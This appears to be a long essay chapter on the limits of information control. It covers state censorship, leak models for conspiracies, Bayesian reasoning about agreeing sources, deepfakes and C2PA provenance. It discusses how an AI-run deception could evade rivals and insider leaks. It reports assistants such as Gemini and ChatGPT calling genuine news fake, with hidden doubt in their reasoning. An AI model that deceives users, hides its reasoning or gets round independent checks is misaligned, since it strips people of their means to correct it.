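Someone who owns a feed and an encyclopedia still can't control what their users hear from a neighbour. A false picture lasts only if the fourth and fifth premises hold, meaning that corrections don't catch up and that people either miss the manipulation or fail to repair the damage. Several governments have spent decades trying to achieve this with police, prisons and radio transmitters, and their results are the best available guide to how hard it is.

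### North Korea

North Korea probably comes closer to total control than any other modern state. Its people have no access to the internet. Since 2006 the law has required radios and televisions to be fixed to state channels. State transmitters also broadcast noise over foreign stations. A 2020 law punishes spreading large amounts of foreign material with life in a labour camp or death. A 2023 law targets South Korean slang and even fonts, according to 38 North's *The Importance of Foreign Information Access in North Korea* (2025).

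Foreign media still got into North Korea. Smugglers carried thousands of USB sticks and memory cards over the border every month, the BBC reported in 2025, and South Korea's government broadcast television programmes into the country. Radio stations got past the jamming by using many frequencies at once. At the start of 2025, a listener at 11 pm could find 11 foreign stations on 25 frequencies, and on most nights several were clear (38 North's *North Korea Has Scored a Major Victory in the Battle Against Information* (2025)). If the jammers had a 95% chance of blocking each frequency, independently of the others, at least one of the 25 would still get through on 72% of nights (1 − 0.95²⁵), compared with 26% if there were only six frequencies.

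By July 2025, six stations were still broadcasting into North Korea. The US government had stopped the broadcasts of Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, and four South Korean stations had gone off the air. Total broadcasting, counted across all frequencies, fell from 415 hours a day to 89. North Korea's censors didn't cause this drop, so the flow of outside news had depended on foreign governments willing to pay for it.

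Nobody knows how many North Koreans listened to foreign radio. In a 2010 survey of 250 escapees and North Korean businesspeople in China, 77% had a radio that could receive foreign stations, but a 2022 survey of 100 people inside the country found that only about one in five had one. People who leave are probably more interested in foreign media than those who stay, so the 2022 survey is likely the better guide, although it was small.

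Entertainment, and not just news, often changed people's minds. Hannah Oh, who escaped North Korea in 2019, remembered a South Korean sitcom in which debt collectors chased a man but nobody punished his family. She said the whole family would have suffered in North Korea. A censor looking for political messages might have found nothing wrong with the episode.

But learning the truth didn't allow people to change their government. A government with enough force can survive even if many people stop believing it. DW's *North Korea ramps up executions over foreign media, says NGO* (2026) describes a human rights group's interviews with 880 escapees, which found that the authorities condemned 38 people to death over foreign culture, religion and "superstition" in the five years after the border closed in January 2020, up from 7 in an equal period before.

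### The Soviet Union and China

The Soviet Union began jamming Voice of America in 1948, and it jammed Radio Liberty, another American-funded station, from its first day on the air in 1953 until November 1988. It spent considerably more on jamming Western stations than those stations spent on broadcasting. Parta estimates in *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* that Western radio still reached about a quarter of Soviet adults in an average week. Parta ran audience research for Radio Liberty, which had reason to want a high figure, and the estimate was based on interviews with Soviet citizens travelling abroad. But Soviet archives and later surveys inside the country gave similar results.

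Soviet jamming reduced the audience for Western radio. About half of listeners said they tuned in less often after jamming intensified in 1980, and Radio Liberty's weekly audience rose from 10% to 16.8% of adults in the year after jamming ended. But listeners used the broadcasts to check official news and told other people what they had heard. Parta argues that this competition often forced Soviet media to stay closer to the facts, which would have helped even people who never listened. Western radio had more trouble changing opinions about Solidarity, the Polish trade union movement, because Soviet media had persuaded people that the movement threatened them.

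China lets much more through. The political scientist Margaret Roberts divides its censorship methods into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means punishing people. Friction makes information harder to reach, for example by blocking foreign websites or moving search results down. Flooding distracts people with large amounts of other material. In Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored*, Roberts calls all three "porous and incomplete". They work because most people don't try to get round them. According to China Books Review's *Behind the Great Firewall*, Roberts found that only 30% of Chinese internet users knew about the system that blocks foreign sites, and 5% had ever got past it.

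The half-billion government posts a year are an example of flooding. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Roberts, who made that estimate, found that the posts mostly changed the subject and rarely argued with critics. Much of what researchers know about the system comes from leaked official documents.

Making information harder to reach works less well when people have a strong reason to look for it. APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* describes what happened when China suddenly blocked Instagram in 2014. Many users got round the block to recover their pictures, and soon moved on to banned political material. A controller who hides things gradually is therefore harder to resist than one who does it overnight.

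### What a controller would have to falsify

Suppose someone who controls every screen in Weirbridge wants residents to go on believing that the water is safe. Many kinds of evidence could contradict the story:

| Evidence | What it could reveal | What the controller would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Eyewitnesses | The night operator saw the chlorine reading | Silence or discredit everyone who was there |
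| Physical traces | There are river bacteria in the pipes, and residents are ill | Clean the pipes and explain the illness |
| Instruments | The sensor log and home test kits show contamination | Alter every device, including any it doesn't know about |
| Prices | Bottled water sells out and gets more expensive | Hide the shortage or end it |
| Foreign media | A newspaper abroad prints the operator's account | Block the paper or deceive its reporters |
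| Offline archives | Someone has kept a printout of the log | Find and destroy every copy |
| Rival governments | A country downstream tests the river | Corrupt its laboratory or make a deal |
| Rival AIs | Another firm's system compares the log with hospital admissions | Deceive it, disable it or get it to collude |

The fakes also have to agree with each other. Eight kinds of evidence make 28 pairs (8 × 7 / 2), and a mismatch in any pair could expose the deception. Real records mostly agree without anyone having to make them match, because the same event produced them.

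The Chernobyl disaster shows how several of these checks can work together. When a reactor exploded in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, the government, which controlled every Soviet newspaper, imposed an information blackout. But the wind carried radioactive dust to Sweden, where it was found on a worker's shoes at a nuclear plant about 900 miles away. Swedish physicists traced the dust to Chernobyl. According to a course page at Bowdoin College, Sweden demanded information for a full day before Moscow issued a 44-word statement.

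One contradiction can expose many fakes if they depend on the same false fact. Suppose 40 stories cite the same laboratory as proof that Weirbridge's water passed its tests. A resident goes to the laboratory's address and finds a car park. Her discovery removes the evidence for all 40 stories and gives people a reason to doubt anything else from the same publishers. But she needs an uncensored way to tell people, and they still won't know what is in the water. After Chernobyl, the lack of reliable information led to harmful rumours.

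### Rival AIs as a check

A competitor's AI could compare thousands of stories with sensor logs and satellite pictures overnight, and its owner might gain a lot from exposing another firm. The Soviet Union was in a similar position during the Moon landing. Its astronomers tracked the mission, and it had a strong interest in exposing a hoax. Hagen (2022) says in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that this point has considerable weight.

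Comparing an AI's answers with a rival's exposes a mistake only if the rival doesn't make the same one. Evidence from autumn 2026 is mixed. ChatGPT cited the fake local newspapers in NPR's test while Google's products avoided promoting them, so comparing the two would have helped. But Gemini and Copilot both repeated the false accusation against James Talarico. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, warns that similarly tuned models could narrow the range of views people express. That similarity would also make the models worse checks on each other.

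Rivals might also disappear or stop competing. Rose Hadshar told Qureshi that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union fell partly because other powers conquered or outcompeted them, and that a single world power would have no such rival. Several powers might instead use AI to enforce a permanent deal among themselves, though Hadshar wasn't sure this would be technically possible.

### Leaks by insiders

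A controller also has to keep its own people quiet. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, gave a formula for the chance, L, that a conspiracy with N insiders comes to light within t years:

L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here p is the chance that any one insider leaks the secret in a given year. With N insiders, the chance that nobody leaks it that year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The formula uses this as a yearly rate of exposure.

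Grimes set p at about 4 in a million, the lowest of three estimates from real cases. That estimate comes from PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden exposed after about six years. Grimes assumed that all 30,000 of the agency's staff knew about it and that the chance of exposure had reached 50% by the time he did.

With 1,000 insiders, the chance of a leak is about 0.4% a year and about 4% over ten years. With 100,000 insiders, it is about 33% a year and more than 95% over ten years.

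These numbers are less precise than they look. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that three cases are far too few and that the insider counts are guesses. One of the three, an FBI scandal over forensic evidence, gives a leak rate 60 times higher. At that rate, a secret shared by 1,000 insiders would have an 89% chance of exposure over ten years instead of 4%.

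All three cases are also conspiracies that were exposed. Nobody can count those that stayed secret, so the true leak rate could be lower. It could also be higher. If only 300 NSA staff knew about PRISM, the leak rate would be about 100 times higher than Grimes assumed. The predictions also depend on how many people would know the secret. Grimes assumed that all 411,000 people working for NASA would have had to know about a fake Moon landing, while Hagen suggests that a few hundred might have been in a position to leak it.

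A leak doesn't always expose a conspiracy either. In the Tuskegee experiment, another of the three cases, American health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis while researchers openly published results in medical journals. In the FBI case, Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors, who ignored them.

The original paper also contained a mathematical error in its treatment of conspiracies whose membership shrinks over time. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed it out three days after publication, in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the equation, but the results for a constant number of insiders, including the two worked out above, didn't change. The general lesson that more insiders make a secret harder to keep is sound, but it was already widely accepted.

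The model is no guide to whether an operation run by AI with almost no human insiders would stay secret. Its formula gives a 0.02% chance of exposure over ten years with five insiders and zero with none, but it counts only exposure by insiders. It leaves out every other way of finding the operation, including all the evidence in the table.

An AI can also give itself away, as Grok did when it brought up South Africa in answers about baseball. But copies of one model are less independent than human employees, so if one copy doesn't reveal a secret, the others probably won't either, even if there are a million of them.

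AI would most reduce the number of insiders needed for work done on a computer, such as running fake accounts or slanting an assistant's answers. North Korea's methods also require people to search homes and guard a border. Until machines can do those jobs, anyone who wants that kind of control over a country will need many human helpers.

### When partial or brief control is enough

Most people or AIs trying to control information would only need to deceive some people for a limited time. In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, AI-generated phone calls imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged people to save their vote for November. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite an estimate that the calls reached 25,000 voters. The estimate doesn't show how many stayed home because of the calls, but a correction the following week would have been too late for anyone who did.

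The Chernobyl news blackout lasted only a couple of days but still did harm. *The Chernobyl' Accident* (CIA, 1987) concluded that accurate information could have allowed faster health precautions, like those taken in Poland. The secrecy damaged trust in the government for more than a year, but that loss of trust came too late to protect anyone from the first days of fallout. Hagen makes a similar point about the propaganda for the Iraq war, which some mainstream sources accepted as a genuine conspiracy only after it had served its purpose.

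The fourth premise therefore seems true for decisions with a deadline, but much weaker for other decisions. The second conversations in the experiments by Costello and colleagues showed that corrections can work well on people who hear them.

A controller may also need to deceive only a few people. Suppose the mayor has to decide at 2 am whether to shut down the waterworks. There is evidence of the leak all over town, but she sees only her assistant's summary and perhaps phones one adviser. Keeping the truth from her until morning is much easier than keeping it from 10,000 residents for a year. A national leader who relies on secret intelligence may be even easier to deceive, because few outsiders can see the evidence and correct a false account.

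Because only a few firms run the main assistants, one hidden instruction could also remove the same fact from everything the mayor, her staff and the local reporter read.

The hardest objection to answer is that people may stop checking other sources. In China, small obstacles are enough to keep most people away from information they could reach. An AI assistant that gives quick and usually correct answers could have a similar effect, because looking elsewhere would seem like wasted effort. Other sources would still be available, but that might make little practical difference until a crisis gave people a reason to use them.

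Physical evidence, rivals and insiders who talk protect best against long-term total control of a whole population. They protect less well against capture, because a feed's owner can keep deciding what it carries even after everyone knows about it, as the Soviet government did with its newspapers. They offer limited protection against influence, which only has to last until people vote or sign something, and almost none against pollution, which can work even if nobody believes it. Total control of one isolated person for one night is also much easier than total control of a country, and it could be enough to start a war if that person can order one.

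## How an observer could know the truth

The easiest person to deceive is someone with only one source of information, such as the housebound resident of Weirbridge who learns about the world from the assistant on her screen. One evening it tells her that the tap water is safe. She wonders whether someone has taken control of the assistant, and whether anything it could show her would answer that question. Philosophers have worked on similar problems for nearly four centuries.

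### Perfect control

She is comparing two hypotheses. The first is that the assistant is honest and the water is safe. The second is that the water is contaminated, and a controller makes the screen show exactly what an honest assistant would show if the water were safe. She asks for the sensor log and gets a clean one, as both hypotheses predict. She also asks for live video of the pumps and a call with the night operator, and the results again fit both. Since everything on the screen is equally likely under either hypothesis, it can't favour one over the other. If she began by giving the second hypothesis a 1 in 1,000 chance, she should still give it 1 in 1,000 after a year of questions.

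Descartes described the extreme version in 1641, with an evil demon that falsifies everything a person perceives. The resident is better off because she can still trust what she sees and touches for herself, such as her kettle. But a real firm runs her assistant, while nobody has reason to think the demon exists. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, worries that AI fakes will combine into "synthetic realities" that are hard for the people inside them to disprove.

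The hypothesis that someone controls the assistant doesn't by itself predict a reassuring message, since a controller might just as well want a panic. To make it fit what she saw, she has to add that the controller wants residents to stay calm, can forge logs and can imitate the operator. Each addition improves the fit but lowers the prior probability of the whole hypothesis.

### What the replies to scepticism achieve

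The philosopher G. E. Moore held up his hands and argued that he was more certain of having them than of any premise in an argument for doubting it. This is a fair reason to reject scepticism about hands, but it gives the resident little reason to dismiss doubts about the chlorine level in a building she has never visited. She is no more certain of that level than she is that firms sometimes lie.

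In a 1970 example from Fred Dretske, a zoo visitor sees a zebra. He hasn't checked that it isn't a cleverly painted mule, but on an ordinary day that possibility isn't relevant, and he knows it's a zebra. In the same way, people can learn things from the news without first ruling out every far-fetched way it could be false. But a possibility can become relevant, as hidden instructions in an AI assistant did after someone altered Grok's instructions in May 2025.

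Bertrand Russell preferred to believe in the ordinary world because it was the simpler explanation of what we experience. If a cat is in one corner and later turns up hungry in another, the simplest account is that a real cat walked across the room and hasn't eaten. In Weirbridge, clean water would explain why the log, the video and the operator all agree, whereas if the resident's information were controlled, someone would have to make them agree. This gives her a reason to start with a low probability of control. How low depends on how much work the control would take, so the argument is strong against a demon but much weaker against a firm that already produces every word she reads.

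Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that a brain that had spent its whole existence in a vat couldn't think that it was in one, because its words had never been connected to real vats. His argument doesn't help someone who learned to talk among real people and lost contact with them recently.

According to Alvin Goldman's reliabilism (1979), a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't prove that the process is reliable. On this view, the resident can know that the water is safe if the assistant is honest and accurate, but reliabilism gives her no way to find out from the screen whether she knows it.

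### Suspicion that came from the news

The resident's suspicion must also have had a source. Suppose she read on her screen about Grok and the Hanover Institute, and concluded that somebody controls everything she sees. If she is right, the controller supplied those two stories as well, and she has no reason to believe them. If she believes them anyway, she is trusting at least some of what the screen shows her.

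Some suspicion can still be rational. Suppose a newspaper prints the sentence "Some of what we print is false." If the sentence is true, the paper contains a falsehood, and if it is false, the sentence itself is a falsehood. A reader can therefore be certain that the paper has printed something false, even if she doesn't trust it at all. But she can't conclude from this that everything in it is false. Similarly, news about manipulation can justify doubting some of the news, but not all of it.

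Reports of manipulation are evidence against total control, because a controller who decided everything that was published would usually leave them out. The evidence is mild, though, because a clever controller might allow a few reports in order to look honest or to make people give up on finding the truth.

Otto Neurath compared people's knowledge to a ship that its sailors have to repair at sea. They can replace any plank while standing on the others, but can't pull up all of them at once. In the same way, the resident could use a newspaper to check the assistant, and later use the assistant to check the newspaper. This works only if she has a second channel and there is some chance that whoever controls the first doesn't also control the second.

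### Counting sources

Once control is imperfect, evidence starts to matter. Bayes' rule describes how much, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Under perfect control, the ratio was 1, so the evidence never changed the odds.

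Suppose the claim is that the pump at the waterworks has failed again, and the resident starts with odds of 1 to 9 that it's true, a 10% chance. Each source would report a failure with probability 0.9 if it had happened and 0.1 if it hadn't, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 9. If three independent sources report it, the ratios multiply to 9 × 9 × 9 = 729, and her odds become 729 to 9, or 81 to 1.

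If one controller wrote all three reports and is about as accurate as an ordinary source, the three count as one report, and her odds are only 9 to 9, or 1 to 1.

Usually she won't know which of these situations she is in. Say there is a 5% chance that one controller writes everything and a 95% chance that the sources are independent. The chance that all three report a failure is then:

- if it happened: 0.95 × 0.9³ + 0.05 × 0.9 ≈ 0.738
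- if it didn't: 0.95 × 0.1³ + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006

The ratio is about 124, which raises her odds from 1:9 to about 14:1. Those odds are less than a fifth of what they would be without the 5% chance of common control. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the second line, because three independent sources would almost never make the same mistake, while one controller would make it in all three at once.

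| Her assumption | Three sources agree | Ten sources agree |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 81 to 1 | about 387 million to 1 |
| One controller writes everything | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 5% chance of one controller | about 14 to 1 | about 8 to 1 |

In the bottom row, ten agreeing sources leave her less confident than three do, because honest sources sometimes miss things. If each honest source has a 90% chance of reporting a real failure, all ten will report it only about 35% of the time, whereas a controller's ten sources always agree. Perfect agreement is therefore evidence of a controller, and it raises her estimate that there is one from 5% to about 21%.

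One dissenting source would help the observer a great deal. If nine sources reported the failure and the tenth didn't, she could rule out a controller who makes them all agree, and the odds that the failure happened would be about 4.8 million to 1. But a controller who knew this would have one source disagree.

These figures also depend on the controller being fairly honest. If the controller would report a failure whether or not it had happened, the 5% chance reduces the weight of three agreeing sources to about 1.6 to 1.

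Ferrara describes a fraud in Hong Kong in early 2024 that exploited this weakness. An employee joined what looked like a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues and then transferred large sums to several accounts. The fraudsters had assembled the meeting from public video and voice recordings. Because the same people had made all the familiar faces, their number added little evidence, however convincing it felt. Phoning one colleague on a number the employee already had would have given better evidence than seeing ten more faces on the screen.

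### When agreement is too good to be true

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) calculates the same effect for police line-ups. Experiments with staged crimes suggested that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. The paper also assumes a small chance that the line-up itself is flawed, for example because the suspect stands out, in which case every witness has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect whether or not he is guilty.

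If that happens in only 1 line-up in 10,000, five unanimous witnesses make the strongest case against the suspect, and ten make a weaker case than three. If it happens in 1 in 100, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%.

The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant if all 23 judges voted to convict. Gunn and colleagues show that this rule makes statistical sense if there is a small chance that something has biased the whole trial. The Talmud gives a different reason, that the court had to delay the sentence overnight in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

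Another of their examples is closer to asking an assistant the same question again. A common test for prime numbers wrongly accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so a program repeats it until an error is almost impossible. But a memory fault could make the program accept every number, which would make repeating the test useless. The chance of such a fault is tiny, but far larger than the error rate the repetitions were supposed to achieve.

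Whether unanimous reports should raise suspicion depends on how often honest sources would disagree. If each source had a 99% chance of reporting a real pump failure, ten reports would give the resident odds of about 20 to 1 and three would give about 18 to 1, so the extra sources would help slightly. Every outlet reports the same winner of a national election, and their agreement is no reason for suspicion. Forty identical accounts of what the mayor said in a corridor are much more suspicious, because real witnesses would differ on the details.

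### Trusting what others say

The calculation assumed the figures 0.9 and 0.1, but the resident needs a source for them. David Hume's answer in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) was experience. He argued that people trust reports because they have usually found that the facts match them.

C. A. J. Coady objected in *Testimony* (1992) that hardly anyone has done the checking. The resident has checked only a tiny fraction of what she has heard against the facts. If "experience" means everybody's experience, she knows about most of it because other people told her, so the argument is circular. Coady concluded that trust in testimony is basic, much like trust in one's own eyes, and stands until there is a reason for doubt.

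A deliberate deceiver is a problem for both views. Hume's method works if errors are spread across subjects. Suppose 1% of the assistant's answers are false. If these are scattered at random, checking 100 answers gives a 63% chance of catching at least one. If they are all about the waterworks, which she can't visit, checking answers about the weather and the football scores will never reveal one. The mayor's two years of good advice likewise can't rule out false answers on subjects nobody has checked. Coady's default trust is meant to give way when there are grounds for doubt, but a competent deceiver will try not to provide any.

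Goldman returned to the subject in *Experts* (2001), which asks when a second expert's agreement with the first adds evidence. It does if, once the first has spoken, the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. This doesn't require the second expert to be fully independent. Disciples who repeat whatever their guru says would agree in either case, so their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are.

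Suppose a second assistant copies the first 80% of the time and otherwise does its own research, with the usual 0.9 probability of reporting a pump failure if there is one and 0.1 if there isn't. When the first reports a failure, the second agrees 98% of the time if the report is true and 82% of the time if it is false. The ratio of these rates is about 1.2, compared with 9 for an independent source, so the resident learns only a little from asking the second assistant.

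### Recordings as a backstop

Recordings used to let people check testimony without relying on more testimony. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) calls them a backstop for testimony because they can correct a false account after the fact. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official at Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released an audio recording. Fukuda said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his because he only ever heard it through his own body, but he soon had to resign.

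Rini thinks that recordings matter even more for discouraging lies, because people take more care to tell the truth about public events when they know that somebody may have filmed what happened. Convincing fakes threaten both functions, and can do so without fooling anyone. An official in Fukuda's position can now say that the recording is AI-generated, and sometimes that will be true. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the advantage this gives a guilty person the liar's dividend.

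An early case came in late 2018, when Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of sight for months. The video was probably genuine, but some opponents said that AI had generated it, and the accusation contributed to a failed coup attempt.

Rini argues that if this goes on, a recording, like a painting, will be only as credible as the person who made it. A second recording from another angle used to settle doubts about the first, but software can now fake that too. A digital signature can tie a file to a camera or a newsroom, but viewers still have to trust whoever signed it.

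Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that the damage is a matter of degree, because fakes reduce the amount of information a video carries. Carlson (2021), in *Skepticism and the Digital Information Environment*, expresses that amount as the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule.

Carlson objected that genuine recordings had multiplied too. By May 2019 people were uploading 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Suppose that an accident at the waterworks had a 2% chance of being filmed in 1995 and has a 60% chance today. Fakes would have to become more than thirty times as common before a video of the accident was weaker evidence than it would have been in 1995. Carlson guessed that genuine recordings had multiplied faster than fakes.

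That was a reasonable guess in 2021, but the chance that someone films a real accident can't rise above 100%, while the chance of a fake could keep growing for a long time. Once people film most events, Fallis is right about any further increase in fakes.

More cameras also make the absence of a video informative. If a real accident has a 60% chance of appearing on video and a false rumour has a 3% chance of leading to a fake video, then finding no video cuts the odds of an accident to about two-fifths of what they were. This only works if the feed would have shown the resident a video if there were one.

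Fakes can also do harm when people end up believing the truth. In Goldman's well-known example, a man drives through a district full of barn fronts with nothing behind them and happens to look at the one real barn. He correctly believes that it's a barn, but many philosophers deny that he knows it, because he would have believed the same of any of the fakes. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, finds that deepfakes create a similar risk, and that one leading theory of knowledge then implies that people can't get knowledge from online videos. *Real Fakes* also argues that fakes can destroy knowledge without producing any false beliefs. In practice, the resident can't act with much confidence on a genuine video of the flooded pump room.

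### Was it ever the camera?

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, thinks that Rini starts from a mistaken account of why people trusted recordings. On this view, people always relied on a social practice in which photographers and editors follow rules and colleagues punish those who break them, not simply on how cameras work.

The history of photography supports this. In 1869, after a fraud trial over photographs of ghosts, the *New York World* asked who could ever trust a photograph again. In 1871 Eugène Appert sold faked photographs of atrocities by the Paris Commune, made by posing actors and pasting the rebels' heads onto their bodies. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody faked. Photographs could still be faked after that, but those in newspapers became trustworthy as journalists came to treat "faker" as an insult and built a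 profession around not faking.

Habgood-Coote also suggests that people may check different kinds of testimony against one another, without relying on any single kind to verify the rest. If so, society could manage without recordings as a special kind of evidence, as long as the remaining sources don't share errors.

The essay called most deepfakes obviously bad, which was fair in 2022 but isn't now. Its main argument doesn't depend on deepfakes being bad, though, and it seems right about where trust came from. It is less reassuring about the future. Professional norms took decades to form, and they worked because a faker had a name, an employer and a career to lose, which invented accounts don't have. Norms also need people to enforce them, so they would protect the resident much less if one firm's software took over the jobs of the photographer, the editor and the critic.

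### When a conspiracy theory deserves belief

Someone who tells the resident that one firm secretly writes all her news is offering a conspiracy theory, meaning only an explanation that involves a group acting in secret. Brian Keeley, in *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), doubted that any simple test could separate bad conspiracy theories from good ones. A lack of proof isn't enough to reject the theory, because real conspirators hide the proof.

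Keeley objected that when such a theory survives for years, the believer has to add to the plot every reporter, court or laboratory that contradicts it. Eventually the believer has to distrust so many people and institutions that no grounds remain for believing anything, including the theory. The resident had the same problem with Grok and the Hanover Institute, but here it develops more slowly.

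M R. X. Dentith, in *The Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories* (2014), argues for judging each theory on its own evidence. Conspiracies are fairly common, so people who dismiss every conspiracy theory will miss the real ones. For example, it sounds paranoid to claim that the famous scholars listed by the Burke Institute have never heard of it, but this was true of at least three of them.

Dentith is surely right that the label settles nothing, and Keeley's point can be part of the evidence in each case. By Bayes' rule, finding no trace of a plot is also never evidence for it, because there would almost certainly be no trace if there were no plot. At best, a perfect cover-up would make finding no trace equally likely, which would leave the odds of a plot unchanged.

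AI weakens Keeley's argument a little, since a plot run by software needs fewer human accomplices. But a theory of total control still has to explain why no foreign newspaper, home test kit or rival firm has exposed the plot. A theory that one named company slants its assistant's answers on one subject has far less to explain, and people can test it.

### An AI that took real news for a fake

In November 2025, an AI model was in nearly the same position as the resident. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, had early access to Google's Gemini 3, whose training data ended well before that month. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes his account. The model refused to accept that the year was 2025. When Karpathy gave it recent articles and images, it accused him of making them with generative AI. It listed "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries and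 pointed to tiny details in the thumbnails of real search results. Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted the date.

More articles from Karpathy could hardly have changed the result, because a prankster and an honest man would both have kept producing them. Each new article therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The giveaways were worthless for a similar reason. A model that finds signs of forgery in genuine pictures would find them in any picture. People who have already decided that a video is fake can make the same mistake.

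With search, the evidence no longer came through the person under suspicion. The model could also choose its own queries, so a prankster would have had to forge answers to questions he hadn't seen. This still wasn't proof, because search results also reach a model as text, and whoever runs the software could alter them.

The model's starting assumption was also at fault. Companies release a model months after its training data ends, and people keep using it long after that, so unfamiliar news is normal and isn't evidence of forgery. Karpathy also suspected that he had an early version with an outdated system prompt, which may have made the problem worse.

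Even access to search didn't always fix the problem. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes how the model responded to questions in February 2026. In its written reasoning, the model treated search results about the US government as satire or an alternate reality, and guessed that someone was testing it with simulated news. Its final answers were nearly always sensible, and users who didn't open the reasoning would have seen no sign of the doubt.

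Other assistants made similar errors where users could see them. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT told *Wired* that the capture hadn't happened. ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days later, after searching the web, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). Perplexity had suggested that reports of the capture probably came from misinformation. CJR warns that such answers could wrongly persuade users that someone has manipulated them. If the resident's neighbour messaged her about a real leak, an assistant like this might talk her out of believing it.

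Unlike the model, she can ask a neighbour to buy a water-testing kit from whichever shop he likes and use it in her kitchen while she watches. To fake the result, a controller would have to guess which neighbour she would ask and which shop he would choose, and get to the shop before him.

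## Technical proof that a record is genuine

The resident can use the test kit to find out what is in her water tonight, but not what was in it last Tuesday. For that she needs records, such as the sensor log or a photograph of the flooded pump room, and a way to check whether anyone has forged or altered them.

### Hashes and signatures

Most technical methods start with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. A common one, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same hash, but changing one digit of the sensor log gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the resident writes down the log's hash on Wednesday, she can hash the file again on Friday to check that it hasn't changed. She can't use the hash to check whether the log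 was accurate.

A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for the file. The waterworks creates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. Its software combines the private key with the log's hash to make a signature, and anyone can use the public key to check it. A valid signature proves that someone who had the private key signed exactly this file. People rely on an organisation called a certificate authority to issue a certificate confirming that the key belongs to the waterworks.

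### Content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards body, uses signatures to give images, video, audio and documents a checkable history. It calls these histories content credentials. Suppose the night operator photographs the pump room with a camera that supports them:

1. The camera hashes the picture and writes a record, or manifest, that contains the hash and states that the camera created the image.
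2. It signs the manifest with a private key stored inside the camera.
3. The newspaper's picture editor crops the photograph. The editing software notes the crop, lists the original as the parent of the new version, and signs a second manifest with a new hash.
4. A reader's software hashes the picture it received and compares the result with the latest manifest. It checks the signature, checks that the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list and that nobody has revoked it, and then follows the history back to the camera.

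C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes three possible results of checking a file for credentials. "Valid" means nobody has altered the file since the last signature, "trusted" means the signer is also on the trust list, and the third result is that the software found no credentials. None of these results means the picture is truthful, and C2PA (2025) states that credentials don't establish whether the recorded history is true.

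A genuine camera can therefore sign a fake scene. Someone could generate a picture of a flooded pump room, display it on a good monitor and photograph the monitor. The photograph would pass every check because the camera really did take it. Sony's system for press photographers also records depth, which can reveal a flat screen, but a forger could still flood a different room and photograph that.

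A thief who gets a camera's private key can sign any picture as if the camera had taken it. The certificate authority can revoke the certificate, but only after somebody notices the theft. A software flaw can do similar damage. The Wikipedia article *Content Credentials* describes a flaw in a Nikon system that gave valid signatures to images that mixed authentic photographs with other material. Nikon then revoked the certificates. The checking software can also be wrong, as TheDropTimes' *Drupal Content Credentials Alpha 2 Tightens C2PA Verification but Leaves Trust Gaps* (2026) points out.

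The simplest way to defeat content credentials is to remove them, either by taking a screenshot or by exporting the file through software that drops the attached data. C2PA suggests two backups, an invisible watermark in the picture that links to the manifest and a fingerprint, which is a number calculated from the picture's content that a database can match to a stored manifest. C2PA acknowledges that people can remove or imitate watermarks and that fingerprint matches are only probable.

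C2PA advises caution about files without credentials, but at present nearly all files lack them. *5.8% of images carry C2PA provenance information* (2026, in Japanese), from the trade site Media Innovation, reports that the company Uravation found C2PA data in only 5.8% of images across 31,734 checks on its AI image checker. People probably use such a tool for images they already doubt, so the figure for all images could be quite different. If 6% of genuine photographs have credentials and no fakes do, a missing credential multiplies the odds that an image is fake by only 1 / 0.94, or about 1.06.

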